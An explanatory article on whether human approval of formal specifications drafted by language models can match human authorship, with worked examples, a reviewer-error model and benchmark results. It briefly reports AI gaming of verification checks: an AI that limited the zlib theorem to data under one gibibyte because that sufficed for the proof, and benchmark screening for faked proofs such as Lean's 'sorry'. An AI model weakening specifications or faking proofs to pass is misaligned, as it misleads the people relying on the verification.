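# Human approval of formal specifications drafted by language models, compared with human authorship

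## Formal specifications and two ways to obtain them

A formal specification states, in a language with exact meaning, what a program must do. A machine can check code against it, which it cannot do with a paragraph of English. Engineers have used formal specifications to build a few systems that they could prove correct, including an operating-system kernel and a C compiler. The work was too expensive for nearly all other software.

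Large language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, have changed how much work it takes to produce a specification. They can draft one from a description in ordinary language, and they can also write code and proofs. A person who would once have written the specification can now read and approve a model's draft instead. But a proof of correctness is only as good as the specification it starts from, so it matters whether approving a specification is as reliable as writing one.

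### What a verifier proves

A specification for a single function usually consists of a precondition, which the inputs must satisfy before the function runs, and a postcondition, which the outputs must satisfy afterward. For a square-root function, the precondition might be that the input is not negative, and the postcondition that the result squared equals the input, up to rounding. The caller is responsible for meeting the precondition, so if the input is −4, the specification allows any outcome.

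*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) describes a postcondition as an assertion that relates the inputs of a piece of code to its outputs. The link to the inputs matters because a condition on the output alone could require that a list have no repeats, but not that its numbers come from the input.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that code meets its specification for every permitted input. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, comes up most often in work on language models. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) explains how such tools work. The programmer writes the precondition and postcondition next to the code and adds hints, such as a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop. The tool turns these and the code into logical formulas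 and passes them to a solver, which tries to prove them automatically. If the solver proves every formula, the code meets its specification. If it fails, the code may still be correct. Donaldson notes that even renaming identifiers can break a proof that used to succeed. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model has to supply the argument instead, and a small trusted program checks each step.

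Testing cannot give the same result, because there are 2^160 lists of five 32-bit integers and a test suite will try a few dozen of them.

A proof can show that code meets its specification, but not that the specification was the right one. A verifier takes only the code and the specification as inputs. It does not receive the requirement, meaning what somebody actually wanted, so nothing it reports can show whether the specification captures that requirement. According to Dafny's introductory guide, the proof shows that the code matches the annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!" Donaldson warns that no proof checker can catch a mistake in the specification, and he urges special care before letting AI write both the specification and the proof.

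A recent case shows how much a proved specification can leave out. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) describes an AI agent that rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. The post *who watches the watchers* (2026) reports 105 million runs of that code on machine-generated inputs. The runs found no memory faults in the verified code, but they revealed a denial-of-service vulnerability that no specification had ruled out and a memory fault in the Lean runtime, which the proof had assumed to be correct. Neither discovery contradicts the theorem. Taken alone, the theorem would also hold if compression and decompression both left every file unchanged.

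### One request, two specifications

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates", an example that originated with Endres and colleagues. On the keep-one reading, each number stays once, so `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` becomes `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. On the drop-all reading, any number that occurs more than once is removed entirely, so the same list becomes `[1, 3, 4]`. A human programmer would ask which one the client wanted, or know from context, whereas a model chooses based on patterns in its training data. Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". He argues that the gap is as old as programming but that AI widens it, because models produce more code than anyone examines and the code looks right even when it is wrong.

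Here is a postcondition for each reading, in Python. The name `numbers` stands for the input and `result` for the output.

```
# keep-one: keep a number unless it appeared earlier in the list
result == [x for i, x in enumerate(numbers) if x not in numbers[:i]]

# drop-all: keep a number only if it occurs exactly once
result == [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]
```

Lahiri gives `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))` as a typical model response. This code keeps the first copy of each number, so on `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` it returns `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. That result satisfies the keep-one postcondition but fails the drop-all postcondition, which allows only `[1, 3, 4]`. Code for the drop-all reading fails the keep-one postcondition on the same list. On `[5, 6, 7]`, however, both programs return the same result, so a tester who tried only lists without repeats would not discover that there were two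 readings. If a model misreads the request and writes both the keep-one postcondition and the keep-one code, the proof succeeds and the client gets a verified program that does the wrong thing.

A specification is *faithful* if it matches what the person who stated the requirement meant. If the client meant drop-all and wants the numbers left in their original order, the drop-all line above is faithful.

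A specification is *too weak* if it accepts some wrong behaviour. For example, the condition `all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)` requires every number in the output to occur once in the input, but it accepts the empty list for any input.

A specification is *too strict* if it rejects some correct behaviour. For example, someone might add `len(result) < len(numbers)` to the drop-all line, reasoning that removing items makes a list shorter. No program could then satisfy the specification on `[5, 6, 7]`, where there is nothing to remove.

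A specification can be both too weak and too strict. For this client, the keep-one postcondition accepts the wrong output `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and rejects the right output `[1, 3, 4]`. Terms for these faults vary. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject valid implementations and complete if it rejects incorrect ones, so "unsound" means too strict and "incomplete" means too weak. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) uses "overly permissive" for a specification that is enough to verify one program but does not rule out incorrect alternatives. The extreme case is the postcondition `True`, which every program meets.

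A weak specification is easy to miss even here. GPT-4 wrote the condition that accepts the empty list, and Endres and colleagues present it as a correct match for the programmer's intent. Lahiri's version adds a second line, which requires every number that occurs once in the input to appear in the output. This rules out the empty list but still accepts `[1, 1, 3, 4]`, which contains a duplicate. Both versions distinguish the readings, as the two papers need, but they are too weak to be the basis for a proof. Lahiri's version also accepts `[4, 3, 1]`, which is a fault if order matters to the client, and only the client can settle that.

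Preconditions can go wrong in the same way. If a draft includes the precondition that `numbers` has no repeats, code that returns the list unchanged satisfies even the drop-all postcondition, because the precondition excludes every list with repeats. The zlib theorem has a milder version of this problem, since it covers only data under one gibibyte. De Moura says the AI chose this limit because it was enough to complete the proof.

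### Authorship and approval

In authorship, a person writes the formal specification from the requirement without first seeing a draft.

1. A person takes the requirement and works out what it means, including the cases it leaves open.
2. That person writes the precondition and postcondition.
3. A person or a model writes the code, with whatever proof or hints the verifier needs.
4. The verifier runs. If the proof fails, the error messages go back to whoever wrote the code, and the last two steps repeat.

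Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, measured how well models do the third step. They gave off-the-shelf models a finished specification with blanks for the code and proof, screened the answers for known tricks (such as Lean's keyword `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof), ran the verifier and returned any errors. Most tasks allowed five attempts. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Those figures predate the models of late 2025, which Donaldson regards as a step change in formal proof. A spot check of the benchmark's own specifications found a handful that admitted trivial solutions. One cause was that human authors had not captured everything in their own descriptions, so human authorship does not guarantee a faithful specification.

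In approval, a model does the formal writing and a person judges it.

1. A person states the requirement in ordinary language.
2. A model drafts the specification.
3. A person reads the draft and accepts it, corrects it or sends it back.
4. A model writes code and proof against the approved version.
5. The verifier runs, and failures go back to the model.

*Beyond Type-checking* (2026) names three tasks a model can do: SpecGen (writing the specification), CodeGen (writing the code) and ProofGen (writing the proof). The only human decision comes between SpecGen and CodeGen. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) proposes a ten-step workflow with a similar division of labour, in which a coding agent builds the proof while a person reviews the statement to be proved (the verification target) and gives strategic direction.

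The verifier does the same work under both arrangements, but they differ in who chooses between readings. An author has to choose one to write the duplicates postcondition, while an approver receives a draft in which the model has already chosen.

Much practice will fall between approval and authorship. A person can rewrite most of the draft, which is nominally approval but takes an effort closer to that of authorship. Or the person can write only the key clauses. For the duplicates function, that might be the single condition that every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input. This settles which reading is meant, and a model can fill in the routine parts about order and missing numbers. One version of this, called "sketching", predates the current models. An engineer writes part of a formula and leaves the hard parts blank, and an algorithm completes it to fit examples of wanted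 and unwanted behaviour. Daniel Neider presented sketching at a 2025 seminar on specifications, which Chechik, Kang and colleagues summarise in *Specification Engineering*. De Moura suggests instead that the user and AI together write a slow program that is obviously correct, and that the AI then write a fast one and prove the two equivalent. The drop-all line above is already close to such a slow program, since it counts every number afresh.

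### Why approval has spread since 2023

Until recently, the main obstacle to formal verification was writing the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, cites the seL4 operating-system kernel, whose 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify. Writing the specification took little effort by comparison. Language models have since made proofs easier to produce, and Kleppmann expects the difficulty to shift to knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about.

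AI now helps produce more code than people can check. De Moura reports that it generates 25–30% of new code at Google and Microsoft, and he argues that people stop reviewing carefully once the code is good enough most of the time. Some teams have deliberately dropped review. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes one such team, the AI group at the security software company StrongDM. According to the manifesto the team published in February 2026, no human writes or reviews code, but people design the specifications, which need not be formal, and curate the test scenarios. A short specification is an attractive alternative for people to read if nobody is going to read the code.

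Few people can write formal specifications. Chechik and colleagues observe that the engineers expected to write them may lack training in specification languages, and that the tools are notoriously hard to learn. Donaldson disputes an older claim that the mathematics involved is easy for any practising engineer; in his experience, writing specifications is harder than that. Mitchell and Shaaban (2025), in *Position*, point out that developers bear the burden of writing and maintaining specifications, and that this burden grows as the code changes faster. Workflows that require a formal specification from the user up front therefore suit a more expert audience, as *Case study* (2026) remarks of vericoding.

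The obvious way around the shortage is to have a model write the draft. In 2023, Endres and colleagues were still asking whether models could turn a programmer's comment into a correct postcondition. By 2025, two of the benchmarks that Bursuc and colleagues list, CLEVER and VERINA, included writing specifications as a standard task for models, alongside writing code and proofs. People who approve a model's draft don't have to write the specification, but they still have to read it, and Kleppmann says that reading a formal specification, like writing one, still takes expertise and careful thought.

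## What approval must achieve to match authorship

Human authors get specifications wrong too, so approval matches authorship if it leaves no more wrong specifications than authors would on the same requirements. Whether approval can meet that standard depends on what people contribute when they write a specification, and on how much of that they still contribute when they read a draft.

### What an author contributes

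Someone who writes a specification interprets the requirement without having seen how whoever writes the code, person or model, interpreted it. A reviewer can also interpret it independently by working out what it should mean before opening the model's draft. Otherwise, the reviewer may only check whether the formula fits the requirement's wording. For example, a postcondition that keeps one copy of each repeated item fits the words "remove duplicates", so the reviewer may approve it even when the client wanted every copy of a repeated item removed.

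The reviewer also has to know what the program is meant to do. Lahiri argues that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct. A client who approves a draft knows the intended behaviour but may not be able to read Dafny, while an engineer can read Dafny but may have misunderstood the client. Authors who work from somebody else's requirement can misunderstand it too, so this risk is not unique to approval. Reviewers still need expertise, though. A working group at the 2025 seminar that Chechik and colleagues summarise called it a bad idea for non-experts to build domain models with a language model's help, because they cannot properly evaluate its output. Domain models describe the part of the world a program deals with.

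A writer also has to make decisions, such as the choice between keep-one and drop-all. At the same seminar, Mauricio Castillo-Effen described preliminary work on how people and models get from a loose requirement to a formal specification. He gave people and agentic AI systems (models that plan and act over many steps) the same task of designing adaptable search-and-rescue drones. The people reformulated the problem repeatedly and drew on unwritten background knowledge before formalising anything. The AI systems wrote well-formed documents, but they tended to fix details too early and to carry misunderstandings from one step into the next. He calls the results "specifictions". The seminar report gives no counts for any of this, so it doesn't show how often drafts go wrong in these ways.

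However, a formal language forces authors to decide only about what they write. A postcondition that never mentions order permits every order, whether or not the author thought about it. Model drafts have the same gaps, and a clause the model guessed also looks exactly like one that follows from the requirement. Approval keeps the forced decisions only if something shows the reviewer where the model made a choice. Another seminar group listed offering several interpretations of an ambiguous requirement among models' strengths, so a team can ask for the alternatives along with the draft.

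Finally, an author can explain why each clause is there and which incorrect program would satisfy the specification without it. Somebody will need that explanation when the requirement changes. An approver may be able to say only that the clause looked right. The model can generate an explanation on request, but that explanation also needs checking. The seminar participants had a related worry that very large batches of changes in "vibe coding", where developers accept AI-written code with little or no review, lead to a loss of knowledge in the team. A fair test for approval is whether the approver could defend each clause without the model's help.

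### The case for approval

A specification is usually far shorter than the code and proof behind it. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested specifications from six real verified systems written in Dafny. In one system, the definition of what an attacker may do is 48 lines long, compared with 15,071 lines of code and proof. In another, the corresponding definition is 23 lines long, compared with 24,747. These are single definitions, not whole specifications, but the difference in length helps explain why developers argue that people can inspect a specification thoroughly by hand.

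That argument shows that people should spend their attention on the specification instead of the code. It is much less useful for deciding whether they should write the specification or read it, because a short specification helps an author as well as a reader.

Reading may still be easier than writing. Someone who could not have written `numbers.count(x) == 1` can probably work out what it means, just as most people read a foreign language better than they write it. How well people understand a formula also depends a lot on its form. Ilia Shevrin and Shahar Maoz tested 181 people on logical formulas and found that removing negations and using fewer operators were among the changes that helped comprehension most (Chechik and colleagues also summarise this work). A model can easily redraft a formula in these ways.

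Readers can miss that a specification is too weak, because the flaw is something left out. In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) rechecked 218 specifications that people had labelled as strong (allowing exactly one output for each input) or weak. They changed 20 labels, 19 of them from strong to weak.

A model's draft may also cover cases that an author forgets. The seminar group that warned against non-experts using models for domain modelling was enthusiastic about experts using them, partly because models can point out edge cases and failure scenarios that experts overlook. But an author can get most of this benefit by writing the specification first and then asking a model for edge cases.

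The remaining argument, that authors make mistakes, is supported by real evidence. *MutDafny* (2025) even calls specifications "as prone to errors as implementations". Two studies of verified systems show what these errors look like.

### Faults in specifications that people wrote

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems in which several computers cooperate to provide one service. Experts had written and verified all three. Through code review and testing, the team found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. The team spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols themselves and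 found none.

IronFleet's specification did not require the server to execute each request exactly once. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and clients resend requests when they suspect a loss, so a server has to recognise repeated requests and ignore them. Otherwise a request to add one to a counter could add two. IronFleet's code did recognise repeats, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this check and ran the verifier again, the proof still succeeded.

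The developers replied that they had known about the omission. They said they did not take linearizability, the consistency property they wanted to prove, to include exactly-once behaviour, and that the application could remove repeats itself. They added a comment to the source code explaining this. Fonseca's team still counts the omission as a bug, because applications generally expect exactly-once behaviour. The episode shows why it helps to have an author available. The developers could say at once what they had left out and why, whereas the researchers admit that the gap was not obvious to them at first.

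The other specification fault was a plain mistake in a test program for Chapar. The program was supposed to check that a client who can see the post "Uploaded" can also see the photo, but its assertion checked the post a second time instead of the photo, so it could never fail.

Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, as the team acknowledges. Goldweber and colleagues looked specifically for specification bugs and found ten in six systems, with at least one in each. The developers confirmed all ten. According to Goldweber and colleagues, each bug allowed, or could have allowed, an unsafe implementation to pass verification.

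- The specification of an encryption library from Amazon Web Services allowed `Encrypt` to return a single zero byte for every input.
- In TrueSat, which decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, the postconditions of one method did not depend on the input at all.
- The specification of the file server daisy-nfsd allowed two operations to return an error every time. Its developers, like IronFleet's, already knew.

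The hardest case was QBFT, a protocol that lets the nodes of a blockchain network agree even when some are malicious. Its specification has to describe what a malicious node can do. One fault restricted malicious nodes too much, and two others allowed messages that should have been impossible. When the team lifted the unjustified restriction, the safety proof failed, and they could construct a concrete violation. The original proof had succeeded because the faults offset each other. A reviewer who checked each clause in turn would have struggled to see this.

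Goldweber's team also reports that in January 2022 the company Notional Finance found a double-spending hole in a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) that it had already verified and deployed. Part of the specification was vacuous, and manual inspection had missed the vacuity.

These studies show that authored specifications can't be treated as a gold standard. They also show that authors mostly fail by leaving something out, and reviewers would have to notice the same kind of omission. The studies don't give an error rate for authors, because the researchers chose the systems, each system contains many specifications, and nobody counted the ones that were right.

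### How many faults a reviewer must find

A simple model makes the comparison between authorship and approval precise. It needs four probabilities:

- *a*, the chance that an authored specification is wrong;
- *m*, the chance that a draft is wrong;
- *d*, the chance that the reviewer finds and repairs the fault when a draft is wrong;
- *f*, the chance that the reviewer spoils a draft that was correct.

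After review, a specification can be wrong in two ways. Either the draft was wrong and the reviewer did not repair it, which has probability m(1 − d), or the draft was correct and the reviewer spoiled it, which has probability (1 − m)f. So:

```
remaining error = m(1 − d) + (1 − m)f
```

Suppose first that reviewers never introduce errors, so f = 0. Approval then matches authorship when m(1 − d) ≤ a, or equivalently when d ≥ 1 − a/m.

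Suppose, as an illustration, that human authors get 10% of specifications wrong and a model gets 30% of its drafts wrong. For approval to match authorship, the reviewer must repair at least two-thirds of the wrong drafts. On 1,000 requirements, that means repairing 200 of the 300 wrong drafts, which leaves 100 wrong, as many as the human authors would have left. If the model gets only 5% of its drafts wrong, approval produces fewer wrong specifications than authorship even when the reviewer catches nothing.

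Real reviewers sometimes spoil correct drafts. For example, a reviewer could add the length condition to a correct drop-all postcondition, making it impossible to satisfy. If reviewers spoil 5% of correct drafts, the required detection rate in the first example rises from 67% to 78%.

Spoiling correct drafts matters even more when most drafts are correct. Review lowers the error rate only if it repairs more drafts than it spoils, that is, if md > (1 − m)f, where m is the share of drafts that are faulty, d is the share of faulty drafts the reviewer repairs, and f is the share of correct drafts the reviewer spoils. If m and f are both 0.05, the reviewer must repair more than 95% of faulty drafts, or the team would make fewer errors by accepting every draft unread. If m is 0.30 and f is unchanged, repairing 12% is enough. As models improve, unnecessary edits therefore cause a larger share of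 the remaining errors. The verifier catches some of these edits, since a proof against an impossible postcondition will fail and somebody will investigate, but it won't catch an edit that makes the specification too weak.

Giving the draft a reviewer and the author none is also a bit unfair. If a second person reviews the authored version and repairs a share *e* of its faults, again without breaking anything that was correct, the author's remaining error falls to a(1 − e). To match authorship, approval must now achieve d ≥ 1 − (a/m)(1 − e). The table uses a = 0.10 and f = 0, and its last column shows the case where the second person repairs half of the author's faults (e = 0.5).

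| Share of drafts wrong (m) | d needed to match an author alone | d needed to match an author plus a second person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

If reviewers are equally good at both jobs, so that d = e, the review terms cancel. Approval then does better than authorship only if m is lower than a, that is, if the model drafts better specifications than the author writes. This matters to anyone who plans to keep the old review procedure and replace the author with a model.

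An author and a reviewer together do more work than a single approver, so a team could use the hours saved to add a second approver. With m = 0.30 and two approvers who each find half the faults, 7.5% of specifications would remain wrong, compared with 10% for a lone author and 5% for an author and a reviewer. This calculation assumes that the second approver is as likely to find a fault the first one missed as any other fault, which is optimistic when the fault is a missing clause.

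### When specification and code share a misreading

The formula counts wrong specifications, but the client suffers only from wrong programs, and a wrong specification does not always lead to one.

When one model misreads drop-all as keep-one and writes both the specification and the code, the proof succeeds and only the reviewer can stop the wrong program. If a person had written the drop-all postcondition and the model had written its keep-one code from the same English request, the verifier would reject the code and somebody would have to look at the request again. Even a wrong specification written by a person can lead the team to recheck the request, because the verifier would also reject drop-all code checked against a keep-one specification.

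This protection requires the code to be written from the requirement. A model that writes code to fit the author's specification will reproduce the author's mistake, and many workflows run in that order. The specification must also conflict with the code, and a specification that is too weak may not conflict with it.

Where both conditions hold, the protection can be large. Suppose, using the same illustrative figures, that all faults are misreadings, and that the author misreads 10% of requirements and the model that writes the code misreads 30%. If they err independently, both misread only 3% of requirements, and a wrong program passes only if their misreadings are also compatible. If one model carries the same misreadings into both the specification and the code, only the reviewer can catch them. To get from 30% down to 3%, the reviewer has to catch 90% of the faults, instead of the 67%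 needed to match the author's 10%.

That estimate depends entirely on the assumption of independence, which software engineers have also made in N-version programming. Separate teams write several programs from one requirement, the programs run side by side, and the majority answer wins. This relies on separate teams making different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

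In the experiment, 27 students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, each wrote their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. They all worked from one requirements document, which the researchers had corrected after an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the collection. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

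Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right results on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, each at its observed rate, two or more would be expected to fail together on fewer than 130 tests. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

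About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. These shared faults came from the problem and from how people think about it, and the researchers blamed none of them on the requirements document. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line but forgot one of the two ways they can. When the researchers asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were strikingly similar.

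Some pairs of programs shared many more failures than others. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one California program failed on all of them, though chance would predict less than one shared failure. Yet across the whole experiment, about 92% of the tests that caused any failure did so in only one program, so a comparison with a second program would usually have exposed the error.

The experiment is limited because it used a single problem, small programs (327 to 1,004 lines) and mostly students with little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and Knight and Leveson accused them, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, of misstating what it had done. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson conclude only that separate versions may be less reliable together than independence predicts, not that they are useless.

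The 3% figure is therefore too optimistic, but a separate author still has an advantage. In the worst case, the model misreads every requirement that the author misreads. Both are then wrong on the same 10% of requirements, and the reviewer of a draft again needs to catch 67% of its errors. The actual figure is between 67% and 90%, depending on how many misreadings people and models share. Knight and Leveson's results can't show how many they share, because they studied people and programs. But models learn from text that people wrote, so they very likely pick up some of the same misconceptions.

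A team can recover part of the protection without a human author by giving the requirement to one model for the specification and to a different model for the code. The seminar group on language models recommended something similar, a diversity of models for cross-checking, because it was concerned about bias when a single model generates both. Versions now take so little effort to produce that people have begun to experiment with generating many of them, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports. But this approach assumes that different models misread a requirement differently, much as N-version programming assumes that separately written versions fail independently. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments cannot justify that older assumption for software with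 extremely high reliability targets. Disagreement between two models shows that at least one of them is wrong or that the requirement is ambiguous, but agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right.

Teams can also compare specifications directly. Knight and Leveson mention a project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues that used two independent formal specifications of the same system and checked mathematically that they were consistent before going on to the next step. The comparison found faults while they were still easy to repair. Today a person could write one specification and a model the other. In a different experiment, Kelly and Avizienis used specifications in three languages, but one person wrote all of them. Knight and Leveson call that independence "syntactic only", and the same is true of a model that drafts one requirement in three notations.

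## How often model-drafted specifications are wrong

Published success rates for model-drafted specifications range from under 2% to over 90%. Some of that spread comes from the models, but much of it comes from what each study counts as a failure. Many count drafts that don't compile or for which a prover couldn't finish a proof. These counts are of little use to an approver, because the tools report compile errors before anyone reads the draft, and an unfinished proof may reflect a weak prover rather than a bad specification. An approver needs to know how many of the drafts that pass the automatic checks are wrong. The best evidence on that dates from 2026 and covers short programming problems.

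### From single postconditions to clause-by-clause repair

In early work from 2023, Endres and colleagues used postconditions written by GPT-4 and other models as checks on real code. The postconditions caught about one in eight bugs in Defects4J, a collection of historical bugs from Java projects. The models are now several generations old, so the figure is out of date. It also measures something narrower than faithfulness, because a postcondition can be true of the correct code and still miss most bugs.

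Later tools stopped having the model write the whole specification in one go. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriSpecGen, which drafts specifications in Lean and repairs them one clause at a time.

1. A model splits the request into atomic requirements, each stating one property that a test can check. The prompt asks specifically for boundary cases and tie-breaking rules.
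2. For each requirement, a model proposes test inputs, including some that the precondition should refuse. A reference program supplies the right outputs, and a model alters some of these to make wrong ones. The tool records which requirement each test belongs to.
3. A model drafts the specification, with a separate clause for each requirement where possible.
4. Lean tries to prove or disprove that the draft treats each test correctly. If it can do neither, a language model decides.
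5. When a test fails, the tool looks up the requirement behind it, and the model rewrites the clause for that requirement.
6. Once every test passes, a model invents harder tests designed to break the draft, and any that succeed start another round of repair.

One example is the request to find the most frequent element of a list. The atomic requirements are that the list is not empty, that no element occurs more often than the result, and that a rule settles ties. The first draft accepted 2 as an answer for `[1, 2]`, although the tie-breaking rule excludes it. The failed test pointed to that rule, so the model changed only the tie-breaking clause.

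With Claude Opus 4.5, VeriSpecGen scored 86.6% on Verina, a set of 189 programming problems with reference specifications in Lean. Verina counts a draft as correct if it agrees with the reference specification on a set of test cases. Across the models Ye and colleagues tried, VeriSpecGen scored up to 31.8 percentage points higher than asking the model directly for a specification. Splitting up the requirement contributed more than any other component of the method.

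If a model picks the wrong reading of "remove duplicates" in the method's first step, the tests and the clauses will both follow that reading. The reference program could expose the error, but only if its writer read the request correctly, and VeriSpecGen allows a model to write that program too. Benchmarks have trusted reference programs, but a team commissioning new code usually doesn't.

### What COINS measured

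*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* compares models with experts on the 164 short Python tasks of HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark. Researchers with several years of theorem-proving experience spent several person-weeks writing a specification for each task in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, and reviewing one another's work. Six models then drafted specifications for the same tasks, using the English description and a correct Python solution. The solution gave them more help than a model gets when the code does not exist yet.

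The researchers checked the specifications with a filter called COINS. Each specification first had to compile. A model then had to prove in Rocq that the specification accepts the right output, first for one test input and then for all of them (756 per task on average). Finally, the researchers collected ten wrong outputs per task by making small changes to the correct programs. If a model could prove that a specification accepts any of these outputs, the specification was too weak and failed.

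Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best. Of its 164 drafts, 128 compiled, 100 passed the first test and 46 passed every test. All 46 also passed the check against wrong outputs, for an overall score of 28.05%. GPT-5 had 25 drafts that passed every stage, Claude 4.5 Opus had 24, GPT-4o had 7, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 had 2.

Nearly three-quarters of the best model's specifications failed the filter, but the filter probably rejects correct specifications too. Only 50 of the experts' 164 specifications passed it, and the other 114 are unlikely to all be wrong. To pass, a specification needs hundreds of separate proofs, all written by Gemini, the strongest prover of the six. If each proof succeeded 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, a perfect specification would pass all 756 tests less than half the time.

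The proofs failed for reasons that don't show a fault in the specifications. Rocq sometimes finished the easy parts of a goal automatically, and the model then applied its argument for the first part to whatever remained. Proving that one list is a reordering of another requires particular library lemmas, but the model often didn't use them and tried to build the argument from scratch. Some proofs ran out of memory because the test values were large.

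Rocq never accepts a proof of something false, so a specification that passes accepts all the right outputs tested. A specification that fails may also accept them, so the scores of 46 and 50 are lower bounds on how many specifications do.

The figures could also overstate how many drafts are faithful, because the last stage can pass a flawed specification. A specification fails this stage only if the model finds a wrong output that the specification accepts and proves that it does, so a missed weakness counts as a pass. This stage eliminated no draft from any model. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* takes this as a sign that a draft which passes hundreds of tests on a simple task is usually precise. That may be right for gross weaknesses, since a postcondition of `True` would have been trivial to prove too weak and would have failed, but the stage could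 have missed subtler ones.

COINS therefore doesn't show that models draft worse specifications than experts. Among Gemini's drafts that compiled, 36% passed the filter, compared with 30% of the experts' specifications. This doesn't show that the model is better either, because the drafts that compiled were probably more often for easier tasks. The researchers also pooled the best drafts from all six models, which gave 59 tasks with a passing draft. For 29 of these, the expert specification had also passed, and the researchers tried to prove that the two were equivalent. They proved full equivalence for 9 tasks. For 3 more, they proved one direction and confirmed the other by inspection. The remaining 17 were unresolved.

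COINS shows how often drafts fail to compile, at least in Rocq with models from 2025. Gemini's drafts failed 22% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1's failed 92% of the time. The researchers examined all 156 such failures from the three strongest models. In 45% the model had mixed up types, such as natural numbers and integers, and in 22% it had forgotten to import a library. These errors take time to fix, but approvers don't have to find them because the compiler does.

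### Drafts that pass every automatic check

*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the proving by having a model write each postcondition twice. One version, written for proofs, defines a correct output, and Lean can run the other on test cases. A theorem states that the two versions agree on every valid input. A computer can check a draft against many tests before anyone proves the theorem.

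The team used this method to test recent models on 300 problems from the programming site LeetCode. A draft counted as correct if it compiled, passed the tests and passed a review by language-model judges for missing requirements and other faults. The team also ran the models on Verina, using that benchmark's own scoring, both with and without test cases in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of drafts accepted on the first attempt. The last row shows a 27-billion-parameter model that the team trained for the task.

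| Model | 300 LeetCode problems | Verina, no test cases in the prompt | Verina, test cases in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.7 | 77.8 | 86.2 |
| Kimi-K3 | 43.8 | 69.2 | 77.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4 | 51.9 | 60.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.8 | 42.1 | 85.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.2 | 44.7 | 53.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.8 | 57.8 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.5 | 50.8 | 67.3 |
| AuXSpec-27B-RL | 65.7 | 84.5 | 91.9 |

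The same model can have a mediocre or a good score depending on the column. The LeetCode test is more demanding because a draft must contain a precondition, both versions of the postcondition and the tests in a fixed layout, and it fails if any of them has an error. Claude Opus 5 scores 57.7% on that test with one attempt and 81.3% with four. On Verina, adding test cases to the prompt doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. An approver can do the same with little effort by stating the requirement with a few worked examples.

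All these figures come from automated checks that accepted or refused drafts. Wang, Yuan and colleagues also had people read some of the accepted drafts, in two separate reviews.

The first review covered the 300 reference problems, which were also written by models. Kimi-K3 wrote and repaired the specifications and programs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned them, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged them, with up to 18 rounds of repair. One of the paper's authors, who had experience with Lean, then compared every component with the problem description without help from a model. This review found errors in 21 problems, and a later attempt to prove the programs correct revealed an error in one more, bringing the total to 22 of 300, or 7.3%.

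That figure also counts faulty programs. Of the 23 faulty components in those 22 problems, ten were programs, ten were postconditions and three were preconditions. A separate tally, which includes errors found while proving that the two versions of each postcondition agree, lists 14 specification errors, or just under 5 per 100 problems. The review alone found nine, the proof attempts alone found two, and both found the other three.

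Some errors probably remain. The review found 12 specification errors and the proof attempts found 5, with 3 in common. If the two searches were independent, the usual estimate from this overlap would be about 20 errors in total (12 × 5 / 3), or 7 per 100 problems. This estimate is rough because the proof attempts can only find places where the two versions of a postcondition disagree.

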